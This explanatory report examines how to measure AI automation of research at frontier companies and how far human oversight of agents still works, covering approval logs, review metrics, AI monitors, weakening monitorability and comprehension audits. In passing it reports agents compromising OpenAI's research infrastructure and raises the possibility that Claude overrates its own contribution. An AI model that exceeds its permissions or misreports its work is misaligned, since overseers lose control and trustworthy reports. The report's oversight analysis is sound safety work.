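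AI also creates new work for people. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees respond with "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, sees this as a familiar result. Since the 1980s, researchers who study automation in safety-critical systems have found that it gives people different work, some of it entirely new, and not just less work.

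Suppose people in the five-task project now also spend ten hours supervising agents, a task that didn't exist before and that AI only assists with. The human-led share rises from 55% to 64% when tasks are weighted by current hours. It stays at 20% when they are weighted by hours before AI, because the new task gets no weight even though it takes up a fifth of people's current hours.

A task that disappears can be just as confusing. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarizing key findings, which AI systems might not need if they can share information in other ways. If the progress reports in the invented project became unnecessary, people would save four hours, but the human-led share of current hours would rise from 55% to 61% because the reports were an AI-led task.

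Epoch AI's researchers accept most of this. They want to add missing tasks, sharpen the descriptions and rate the list again as AI improves. They also acknowledge that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of today's tasks "would completely miss the action". For example, an AI system might search through millions of small changes to a model without forming anything a researcher would call a hypothesis. Raters could then find that people still lead the task "create hypotheses" years after that task stopped mattering.

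They respond that the list was always meant to be used alongside other signals, such as benchmarks and METR's time horizons, which estimate the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. This is a reasonable answer for forecasters, who can compare several imperfect signals, but it is less satisfactory for anyone who wants to base a rule on a single percentage.

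### One task at level 2

A high overall rating can also hide a single task that limits how many projects staff can complete. Suppose every task in the invented project except choosing experiments reaches level 5 and needs no human time. Choosing experiments now takes eight hours, so the same staff can complete at most 12.5 times as many projects as they did before AI. The human-led share is 5% when tasks are weighted by the hours they took before AI, which might suggest a limit of 20 times as many.

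As OpenAI automates its own research, it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It thinks compute may become one too. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues already find that human attention limits what agents produce. Hochstein reads their paper as showing that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working.

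Other evidence suggests that the limit is less rigid. A comment on an essay by METR's Thomas Kwa gives the arithmetic for a strict bottleneck. If engineers spend half their time on things other than code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, even instant coding can at most double their code output. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code is far above that limit. Either AI has sped up the other work too, or much of the new code needs less thought because it wasn't worth writing before. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about how to model this.

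METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Human attention could still be scarce, because people can speed up progress for a while by spending their time on decisions instead of reading routine output, but they then check less.

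How much a low-rated task slows research depends on how many projects one person can make decisions for. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario in which people still set the direction of research but AI does most of the rest, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000. In that scenario, "Decide" might stay at level 2 even though each person would direct a thousand times as much work. Ratings would be easier to interpret if companies published how many people do each of their lowest-rated tasks and how long agents wait for those people.

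## What company logs, payrolls and budgets show

Companies could work out much of this from records they already keep. Payrolls list everyone who does research, scheduling software logs the jobs that run on each cluster of chips, and code repositories store the history of every change. Adding up these records doesn't require anyone to judge whether an agent "led" a task. But companies keep them to pay staff, plan purchases and trace bugs, so the totals need some interpretation before they reveal anything about human labor.

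### Fourteen metrics of four kinds

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking AI R&D automation and its effects. They group them by how a company would collect the data:

| Kind | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI scores on research tasks; scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks; how often a company's checks catch deliberate sabotage; tests for misaligned behavior; yearly falls in the compute needed to reach a given score |
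| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI subverts the research |
| Organization | Researcher headcount and the spread of performance; uses of compute; capital share; actions that AI may take with or without approval |

Experiments measure what AI systems can do under test conditions, which may differ from what a company lets them do at work, and surveys depend on people's memory and judgment. Three of the organizational metrics come straight from ordinary business records: researcher headcount, the distribution of compute, and capital share. Chan and colleagues expect these to be relatively easy to collect. Several others, such as defects and permissions, mainly concern oversight.

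OpenAI and Anthropic have since published figures from their own records. Most show how long agents run, what they cost, how often they succeed and how much code they write.

### Agent hours and agent bills

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. People's share of the combined hours in mid-August was therefore one part in 4.1, or 24%, though their share of the work may differ.

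That would be true only if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a person's time. The human share would be 76% if an agent hour were worth six minutes of a person's time, and 10% if it were worth three hours. Both values are plausible for particular tasks. An agent may finish in an hour what takes a person a morning, or spend all night on a wrong approach. An engineer may also assign three agents to the same bug and keep only the best fix.

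Even counting the agents is difficult. OpenAI's count of concurrent agents includes subagents, so a researcher who starts one agent that launches three helpers appears to be running four. The term "researcher" also covers everyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

By October, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's summary of OpenAI's November report. This suggests rapid growth since August, but the two ratios may not be directly comparable, because August's divides by human workdays rather than by researchers.

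Spending has risen even faster. The investor Tunguz reads OpenAI's chart as showing that the median researcher used $14 of agent time a day in late March. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median was over $600 and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day.

These bills allow a rough estimate of the human share of cost. The table below assumes that a researcher costs the company $4,000 per working day, or $1 million a year.

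| Researcher | Agent use per day | Human share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median, late March | $14 | over 99% |
| Median, mid-August | $600 | 87% |
| Median, October | $2,400 | 63% |
| 90th percentile, mid-August | $7,000 | 36% |
| Heaviest users, November report | $23,000 | 15% |

On this measure, people still account for most of the cost of the median researcher's work, although agents run for several times as many hours. The human share is probably higher than the table shows, because OpenAI values agent use at the prices it charges customers. If running the agents costs half those prices, the human share for October rises from 63% to 77%. The table leaves out the compute used for experiments and training.

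Spending on agents can rise without agents replacing more labor. From late March to October, the median researcher's daily use grew about 170-fold, while the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours roughly doubled. Part of the growth in use came from people who had hardly used agents before.

Use also grew quickly outside research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median user's output, measured in tokens, rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026. Multiples like these depend heavily on how little people used AI at the start. Codex now accounts for over 85% of the output tokens of OpenAI's average lawyer or recruiter, which means that they mostly use an agent instead of a chatbot, not that agents do 85% of their work.

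### What agents finish without help

Success rates come closer to measuring labor, because people don't have to do the tasks that an agent finishes by itself. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete delegated research tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

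How much labor agents save depends on their success rate, here 46%, and on how long people spend writing requests, checking results and finishing failed tasks. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would have taken three hours each, or 300 hours in total. Writing the requests and checking the results takes ten minutes per task, or 17 hours. The agents fail to finish 54 of the tasks alone. If each of these needs an hour of human help, people spend 71 hours altogether, or 24% of the original time. If people redo the 54 tasks from scratch, they spend 179 hours, or 60%.

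The rate also leaves out the work researchers don't delegate. If those 100 tasks had made up half of a team's work and the other half stayed the same, the team would still need 62% to 80% of its original hours.

The success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks and 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. At those rates, a team that delegated equal numbers of the two would see an average of 52%. If it switched to four checks for every coding task, the average would rise to 68% with the same agents. OpenAI's task mix did change between March and October, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed to the improvement. Giving each new model the same sample of old tasks would separate the two effects.

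OpenAI's September account used a looser definition of success that allowed people to help. They did so in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. This help could be a one-line reminder or an afternoon of debugging, so the number of interventions gives little idea of the labor involved. The minutes people spent on each one would be more useful.

Anthropic measures something similar but reports much higher success rates. On the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by how long a person would take, so the higher rate doesn't show that Anthropic's agents were twice as good as OpenAI's. Both companies also use AI to classify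 the results, and their classifiers may differ on what counts as finished.

### Code that nobody would have written

Code is the easiest output to count. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Chan and colleagues cite an earnings call in which Google's parent company said AI generated 50% of its new code. The figures may differ partly because Anthropic measured merged code and Google's parent company measured new code.

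Neither percentage shows whether people write less code than they used to. Suppose the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic took each engineer from 1,000 lines a week to 8,000, and people had written nearly all of the original 1,000. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the new total, people wrote the other 1,600 lines, about 60% more than before. Human-written code would have fallen only if Claude's share were above 87.5%. "More than 80%" is consistent with either a rise or a fall. Some staff clearly do write less, including one who told Anthropic that they hadn't written any code for about five months.

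Much of the extra code also does work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but they didn't save four years of human labor, because nobody would otherwise have made them.

This can change the AI share a great deal. If 5,000 of Claude's 6,400 lines in the example were for work of this kind, only 3,000 of the 8,000 lines were for work the company would have done anyway. Claude wrote 1,400 of those, or 47%. Calculating this for a real company would mean asking engineers which changes they would have made without AI, and they may not know.

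A post on Redwood Research's blog argues that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be much less than ten times as productive. Its author guesses they would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate "lots of very low value code". Anthropic counts only merged code, which excludes drafts that engineers threw away but still includes code for tools that hardly anyone uses.

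Experiments are closer to the purpose of research than lines of code are. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Agent use grew as well, but OpenAI notes that its compute had also grown significantly, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents.

More experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries either. A commenter on Kwa's essay about Anthropic's code figures describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In AI research, a better measure than the number of experiments would be the human hours behind each idea that researchers merge into a core training run. But there are few such ideas, so the figure would vary a lot from one model to the next.

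### Why headcount can rise during automation

Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers separately for each team, such as pre-training or safety, and leaving out business staff and people who build products on top of finished models. They expect automation to reduce the number of researchers eventually, but the number could easily go up before then.

The hypothetical five-task project took 100 human hours before AI and 40 with it. If the laboratory keeps the same number of projects, it needs 60% fewer people. If it runs three times as many, it needs 120 hours for every 100 it used before, so it has to hire. Frontier AI companies are competing to improve their models, and the number of projects they would like to run has no obvious limit.

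Partial automation can make the remaining human work more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore think headcount could stay high or rise for as long as that work, such as setting the direction of research, is the bottleneck. Headcount also changes for reasons unrelated to automation. A company may hire because it has raised money, or shrink because a competitor has recruited its staff.

OpenAI avoided some of these problems by asking its staff how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer among 101 respondents was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, 60 people with agents would achieve about as much as 100 without them. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone would require an answer of 100% for software engineers. The trade was hypothetical, so the survey still measures only opinion.

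Public headcounts usually cover whole companies. Outside estimates put Anthropic at roughly 5,000 employees in mid-2026. Google, which also trains frontier models, has more than 165,000, but most of the difference comes from its other businesses, such as search, advertising and phones. The difference is therefore almost no help in estimating how many people each company needs to develop a model.

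Revenue per employee doesn't show how much human labor is still needed to produce the next generation of AI. Anthropic's revenue is about $9.4 million per employee, compared with $5.1 million at NVIDIA. But serving another customer mostly takes more compute, so Anthropic's figure would rise with demand even if its researchers worked exactly as before.

Official statistics are no better at singling out researchers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists its industry code as 7372 (packaged software). A count based on that code would combine the people who train Claude with those who make accounting programs and video games.

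Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how widely performance varies between researchers, since a growing gap might mean that some people get far more out of AI than others. They list a researcher's compute budget as one possible proxy for performance. In August, OpenAI's 90th-percentile user spent about 12 times as much on agents as the median user. But spending doesn't show what a researcher achieved, and one with a large bill may be using many agents productively or getting little from them.

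### Where the compute goes

Companies track compute closely because it is expensive and in short supply. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide it among training, evaluation, experiments, agents that work for their own staff, and models that serve customers. Anthropic included compute allocation in the measurements it proposed in September 2026.

The most relevant comparison is between internal agents and customers. In this invented example, the company doubles its total compute in a year:

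| Use of compute | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 50 | 90 |
| Experiments and evaluation | 20 | 40 |
| Agents working for staff | 5 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 25 | 50 |
| **Total** | **100** | **200** |

The company's own agents use four times as much compute as before, while customers use twice as much. Business growth alone would probably have increased both by a similar factor, so the company seems to be giving its agents more work. A rise in the agents' share of compute is therefore better evidence of automation than a rise in total compute.

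But the agents' share of compute can be a misleading measure of how much human labor they save. If a new model needs half as much compute for the same task, the agents can do twice as much work while their share stays flat. If the company loses customers, the agents' share rises even if they do no more work. If the agents take longer to solve the same problems, they use more compute without saving people more time.

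Some jobs also fit into more than one category. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts thousands of tasks before the training software adjusts it, so the company has to run the model to train it. One company might record all of this as training, while another might record the attempts as inference. An agent that launches an experiment is similarly hard to classify, because the compute it uses is part of what the experiment requires. Companies would have to agree on the categories before anyone could compare their figures.

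A fall in the computing power used by one class of models can be mistaken for a slowdown in research overall. On August 7, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments. The following week, in the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that the total fell by only around 2%.

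### Five budgets and their capital shares

The simplest of the financial measures is capital share. Chan and colleagues calculate it as:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100%

Total spending includes pay, compute and other costs. A company that hands work to AI is expected to spend more on compute relative to people, but it may also spend more on compute for other reasons. The table below starts with a laboratory that spends $9 million on compute, $1 million on staff and nothing else.

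| What changes | Compute | Staff | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $9 million | $1 million | 90% |
| The laboratory buys twice as much compute for training | $18 million | $1 million | 95% |
| Agents costing $0.1 million replace half the staff | $9.1 million | $0.5 million | 95% |
| Compute becomes half as expensive | $4.5 million | $1 million | 82% |
| Pay doubles | $9 million | $2 million | 82% |

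Buying more compute for training can raise the capital share from 90% to 95% without any automation. Replacing half the staff with AI has the same effect. Cheaper chips or higher pay would lower it, even with the same people doing the same work. Most of these changes could happen in a single year at a frontier AI company.

Another weakness is that the capital share has little room to rise. If staff account for 10% of spending, replacing all of them would raise the share by at most ten percentage points, while doubling the training budget would raise it by five without replacing anyone.

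Chan and colleagues suggest looking at capital share together with the distribution of compute, which would show whether the extra money went to training or to running models. Capital share can't distinguish the laboratory in the table that buys more training compute from the one that replaces half its staff, but agents' share of combined spending on agents and people can. The first laboratory spends nothing on agents, while the second spends $0.1 million on agents and $0.5 million on people, a share of 17%.

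Even with a capital share of 95%, people receive more than 5% of the money, because some of the $18 million in capital spending pays chip designers, factory technicians and power plant workers. If 30% of that $18 million ended up as their wages, people would receive $6.4 million of the $19 million budget, or 34%. Chan and colleagues mention a broader version of the metric, the network-adjusted capital share, which traces spending back through the supply chain in this way. It would be useful alongside a count of embodied labor, though missing supplier data would be a problem for both.

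Company accounts also contain large sums that have little to do with a year's research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes Anthropic's $80 billion loss to the revaluation of notes (a form of debt) as its stock rose. The company's cash flow was positive $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, but these are promises of future spending, and much of that compute will presumably serve customers. An analyst who put the whole amount into the formula would get a capital share close to 100%, regardless of how much work Anthropic's researchers did.

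### Which records to read together

Each of these measures has several possible explanations, but some combinations rule out most of them:

| Pattern in the records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Headcount rises, but human hours per similar project fall | AI does more of each project, and the company runs more projects |
| Capital share rises, but the agents' share of compute doesn't | The company is buying more or costlier training compute |
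| Internal agents gain compute faster than customers do, and succeed more often on a fixed set of tasks | Agents are taking over work instead of just running longer |
| Merged code rises, but the number of ideas that reach a core training run doesn't | The extra code has little value, or something else limits research |
| Human hours per project fall, and agents may take more actions without approval | People supervise less of the work |

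The most valuable missing figure is human hours per project. Payrolls show the total hours a company pays for, but not what people did in them. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies the activity on a researcher's screen, separating ordinary research from work with AI, such as writing prompts and reviewing results. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and employees might reasonably object to being watched. Reporting only team averages would better protect their privacy and still show how teams spend their time.

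Time records would also make it possible to check ratings of how much AI does. Anthropic's AI-led share of research, weighted by human working time, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, some of the underlying ratings come from Claude itself. If the ratings rose while human hours per similar project stayed the same, either people would be spending the saved time on supervision or Claude would be overrating its own contribution.

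Even good records would give late warning. Chan and colleagues point out that many of their metrics register automation only after it has happened, and that automating the last bottleneck could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics. Going from five human hours per project to zero is a small change in hours, but it removes the limit on how many projects the same staff can run. To notice this in time, a company would have to log the last few human tasks separately instead of adding them to a total.

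## Counting the people who test, review and approve

Checking and approving will probably be among the last human tasks in AI R&D, because a company that lets agents write code and run experiments still wants someone to be accountable for the result. People are already moving toward this work. The share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent on "meta-work", or supervising other agents, rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. This labor needs its own count because hours and headcounts don't show whether the checking works. A reviewer who approves without reading looks more productive than one who reads every line, yet leaves the same entry in the approval log.

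Suppose an agent proposes a change to how a model is trained, and an engineer approves it. *Nominal approval* means only that the engineer approved the change, which a company can count from its logs. *Actual review* means that the engineer examined the change first, which leaves traces such as comments, requests for corrections and time spent with the file open. *Demonstrated understanding* means that the engineer can explain, without help from AI, what the change does, why the team chose it and how it might fail. A company can measure this only by asking the engineer. Engineers can stop understanding changes long before they stop approving them, so a company that counts only approvals would notice the loss very late.

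Some staff at frontier AI companies describe this happening to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee who reports having "no idea what I've been up to" on some days. The paper also cites a July 2026 post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny placed Anthropic at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews do the routine checking and people step in only for exceptions.

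### What a click is worth

Anthropic has measured how much protection nominal approval gives. Coding agents commonly ask the user's permission before they run a command, and Claude Code's automatic mode replaces many of these requests with a software check. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) reports that in a trial with 1,053 paid testers, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Users approve 97% of the requests they see.

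The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because if one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. The share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch is much more informative, but a company can calculate it only if it knows which commands were dangerous, and ordinary approval logs don't record that.

Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, people alone would let 864 through and the automated check alone would let through 110. If both examined every command and their mistakes were unrelated, about 95 would get through. Adding a person to the automated check would stop only about 15 more dangerous commands per 1,000, although the log would contain a human decision for every command. This result may not apply to researchers who review a whole experiment, since they have more context and time than someone clearing a queue of single commands.

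### Four metrics and how they mislead

Four of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose relate directly to this work. They consider three fairly easy to start collecting: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, researchers' time, and lists of what AI may do without approval. The fourth, defects by level of review, takes the most effort.

To measure AI's part in high-stakes decisions, a company first has to list which decisions qualify, such as setting the research agenda, starting a training run or releasing a model. It then surveys the people involved each time such a decision is made. Their answers depend on what they regard as deciding. A manager who picks one of two options that an agent researched, ranked and summarized can truthfully report that a person made the choice. It would help to ask how often people rejected the agent's recommendation, or whether they considered anything the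 agent hadn't suggested.

Anthropic has tried something similar with a classifier instead of a survey. The classifier lists the meaningful decisions in a Claude Code session, separates planning (what to do and what counts as done) from execution (which files to change and what code to write), and credits each decision to Claude or the user. On average, people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. This method can cover far more sessions than a survey, but the averages don't measure how much each decision mattered. It can also overstate how independent people are, because a plan that a user copied from another chatbot would look like the user's own.

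Chan and colleagues propose software that would record how many hours researchers spend on review. Those hours need to be compared with the amount of work reviewed. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours a week reading 1,000 lines of code and now spends 15 hours on 8,000 lines. Review time has risen by half, but the time per line has fallen from 36 seconds to less than seven. If the company published only the hours, its oversight would appear to have improved.

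Measuring defects by level of review requires a company to tag each AI-generated output with the review it received, and then trace later defects back to it. Chan and colleagues value this metric because it tracks the oversight gap directly. But companies tend to give their riskiest work to their most careful reviewers, which can make careful review look harmful:

| Type of review | Changes | Defects before review | Defects after review | Final defect rate |
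|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, for risky changes | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Light, for routine changes | 1,000 | 20 | 18 | 1.8% |

In this invented example, careful review removes half of the defects and light review removes a tenth, yet the carefully reviewed code still ends up with nearly three times as many defects as the lightly reviewed code. To compare the levels of review fairly, a company could randomly assign similar changes to each. It would still have to wait for defects to surface, and some flaws in training code may never surface.

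A permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. Someone has to collect the rules from every team and keep them up to date. The list doesn't show how people apply the rules, so "requires approval" could mean a careful review or a request that the user approves out of habit. Agents also do things that no list allows, as OpenAI discovered when agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. Counting the entries is not useful, because permission to start a large training run matters more than fifty permissions to rename files. It is most useful to track when an important action moves from one level to another.

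These metrics are more informative together. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rose.

### What Anthropic means by oversight

One of the three measurements Anthropic published in September 2026 covers oversight, which it describes as the company's ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) says this is worth tracking because agents now pass dozens of separate tasks to subagents and could gradually start making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take.

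For Chan and colleagues, oversight requires people to understand the process as well as be able to intervene in it. An engineer who can stop any agent within seconds still has to know which one to stop. Bodkin and colleagues find that none of the figures from OpenAI or Anthropic measures staff understanding, and that neither company has proposed a level at which its figures would lead to limits. The closest substitute is how often people intervene in an agent's work, but this doesn't distinguish an engineer who spotted a subtle flaw in the method from one who stepped in because the program crashed.

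### Testing models and running them for customers

Testing a model consists of writing the tests, running them, grading the results, and deciding what the results mean for release. AI systems can do much of the first three while people still make the release decision, so the hours for each task should be reported separately. As with chips, the hours spent writing a reusable test should be divided among the models tested with it.

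Published figures show the volume of this work better than the hours people spend on it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, and identified four. At one minute per transcript, reading them all would have kept 4,000 people busy for a year, so software must have done most of the screening. People would still have to define what to look for and judge what the software found, but that work need not grow with the number of transcripts. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations, so a count of Anthropic's own staff would have missed the people who built them.

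Operating a finished model involves a similar division of work. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Software probably made most of these decisions, using detection systems that Anthropic's Safeguards Team designs. Spending five minutes on each ban would have taken 950 people working full time, or about a fifth of the company's estimated staff. The number of bans therefore doesn't show how many people were involved. A better measure would be the hours people spend designing the detectors, examining difficult cases and correcting mistaken bans.

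AI also does much of the monitoring of other AI. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, that developers now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. The monitor can block an action before it does harm. But the institute's tests of new models indicate that many of the properties that make it possible to catch agents are weakening, some faster than its researchers expected. A fall in the human hours spent on monitoring could therefore mean either that the monitoring software had improved or that agents had become harder to catch, leaving people with fewer alarms to investigate.

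### Fewer comments on more code

Open-source projects provide some evidence of how human review changes when people use AI to write code. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from 224 organizations with AI projects. A pull request is a proposed change that other contributors can review before it becomes part of a project. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no use of AI, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

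By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traceable use of AI. The true share is probably higher, because contributors can use AI without leaving a trace. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code than in early 2024.

People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same as before. The rate for pull requests with AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. People reviewed much less of the work from "fleet operators", accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. The share they reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to a median of 40% among projects that were active throughout.

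The amount reviewers wrote changed more. By June 2026, human comments per 1,000 lines of code had fallen to 46% of their early 2024 level where the researchers detected no AI use, and to 36% where they did. Measuring only the share of pull requests with a human reviewer would have missed almost all of this decline.

Despite the fall in comments per line, reviewers may be working as hard as before and spreading their attention over more code. If the typical contributor submits 2.8 times as much code and each line attracts 46% as many comments, the total number of comments rises by about 30%. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover different sets of pull requests. Part of the fall may also have harmless causes. Agents may write longer programs with more routine code, and automatic checks may catch small mistakes before a person sees them. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline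 "suggestive of reduced attention", and acknowledge that open-source projects differ from frontier AI companies in several ways.

### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, with what they call comprehension audits. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A single contribution may involve hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

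Ideally the auditors come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to its code, documents and plans. They choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a lot of code with little review. They study each contribution before telling the people responsible that it was chosen, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to study it beforehand.

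The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors explain what they built, why they built it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the work. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer for them. Somebody in the group must be able to answer each important question, but no single person has to know everything. The auditors look for evidence that the team understood the work when it gave approval, so they give no credit for what people learned while preparing for the audit.

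How much the contributors have to know depends on the subject. In this table, the examples for a change to a training recipe are invented:

| Depth | What it applies to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced it | Why the team chose this mix of data, and what the program does if a file is missing |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Which test scores improved, and how the team dealt with an odd result |
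| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behavior | Nobody has to explain why the model became better at chemistry |

People can meet this limited standard even though nobody fully understands how large models work, because the audit only requires them to know what they did to the model. It also doesn't measure the quality of their judgment. In one fictional case, a team took a shortcut under deadline pressure and still passed because it understood exactly what it had postponed.

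Auditors grade each contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing less serious gaps. A single critical gap results in a failure. A failure halts development of the contribution and the release of any system that depends on it, including releases for internal use or testing. The halt lasts until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem, and it stays in force during an appeal. The same restrictions apply if the team doesn't hold the meeting in time. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

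Staff turnover is a particular risk because the only person who understands a system may leave. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team two months to regain that understanding if it wants to keep building on the work. Individuals face no punishment for failing an audit, which makes them less likely to cheat and keeps the company from scapegoating an engineer who was never given time to understand the system.

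### What 22 audits can detect

A company can't audit everything, so the number of audits determines what it is likely to find. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, each audit has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 22 audits all find nothing is 0.9²², or just under 10%, so the chance of finding at least one failure is just over 90%. Reaching at least 90% takes nine audits if 25% of contributions would fail, and 45 if only 5% would.

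Finding no failures in 22 audits is only limited evidence that failures are rare. If the true failure rate were 5%, there would still be a 32% chance of finding none. A company with this result could say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 13%. Finding one failure doesn't establish a high rate either, because even if only 1% of contributions would fail, there would be a 20% chance of finding at least one in 22 audits.

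The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they missed half and the true failure rate were 10%, they would need 45 audits instead of 22 to have a 90% chance of finding one. The calculation doesn't allow for failures that cluster in the same teams, either. Suppose one team in ten understands none of its work and the others understand all of theirs. If the 22 audits covered only five teams, chosen at random from a large number, the chance of finding a failure would be 41%. Auditors should therefore sample from many teams.

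Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months. The auditors would spend roughly 1,000 hours and company staff 150 hours, or about 52 hours per audit, not counting onboarding and setting up access. These hours also belong in the count of human labor. This is a small amount of work for a company with thousands of employees, but few people outside frontier AI companies have the expertise to do it.

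No company has tried these audits yet, and the grading standards will probably need refining. Bodkin and colleagues want pairs of auditors to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time. Even then, a pilot that found no gaps could mean that staff understood their work well or that the audit was bad at finding gaps. Outside auditors who depend on a company for money or access may also be reluctant to fail it. The public might see little of the evidence, too. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

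### Could AI do the reviewing better?

Anthropic's trial suggests that human review may not be worth keeping, at least for some jobs. The automated check was far better at catching dangerous commands than people were. It also isn't subject to what Neely calls "approval fatigue", in which people who have answered twenty requests simply approve the next one. A company that required a person to approve every command could end up less safe than one that left the decision to software.

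Bodkin and colleagues accept that AI review is important for controlling AI systems, but reply that it can't replace human understanding until someone proves it adequate. They point to a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which calls for explicit human approval before any AI system copies or improves itself, and argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They would drop the human oversight requirement only if developers had a strong safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe without it.

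This reply is only partly convincing. Nobody has proved that tired human reviewers are adequate either, and for approving single commands the evidence favors software. The reply is stronger for whole contributions. A check for dangerous commands wouldn't reveal that a team had misunderstood its own experiment or trained a model toward the wrong goal. If the reviewing model shared the flaws of the model it reviewed, it might miss the same problems, and people would need to understand the work well enough themselves to catch them.

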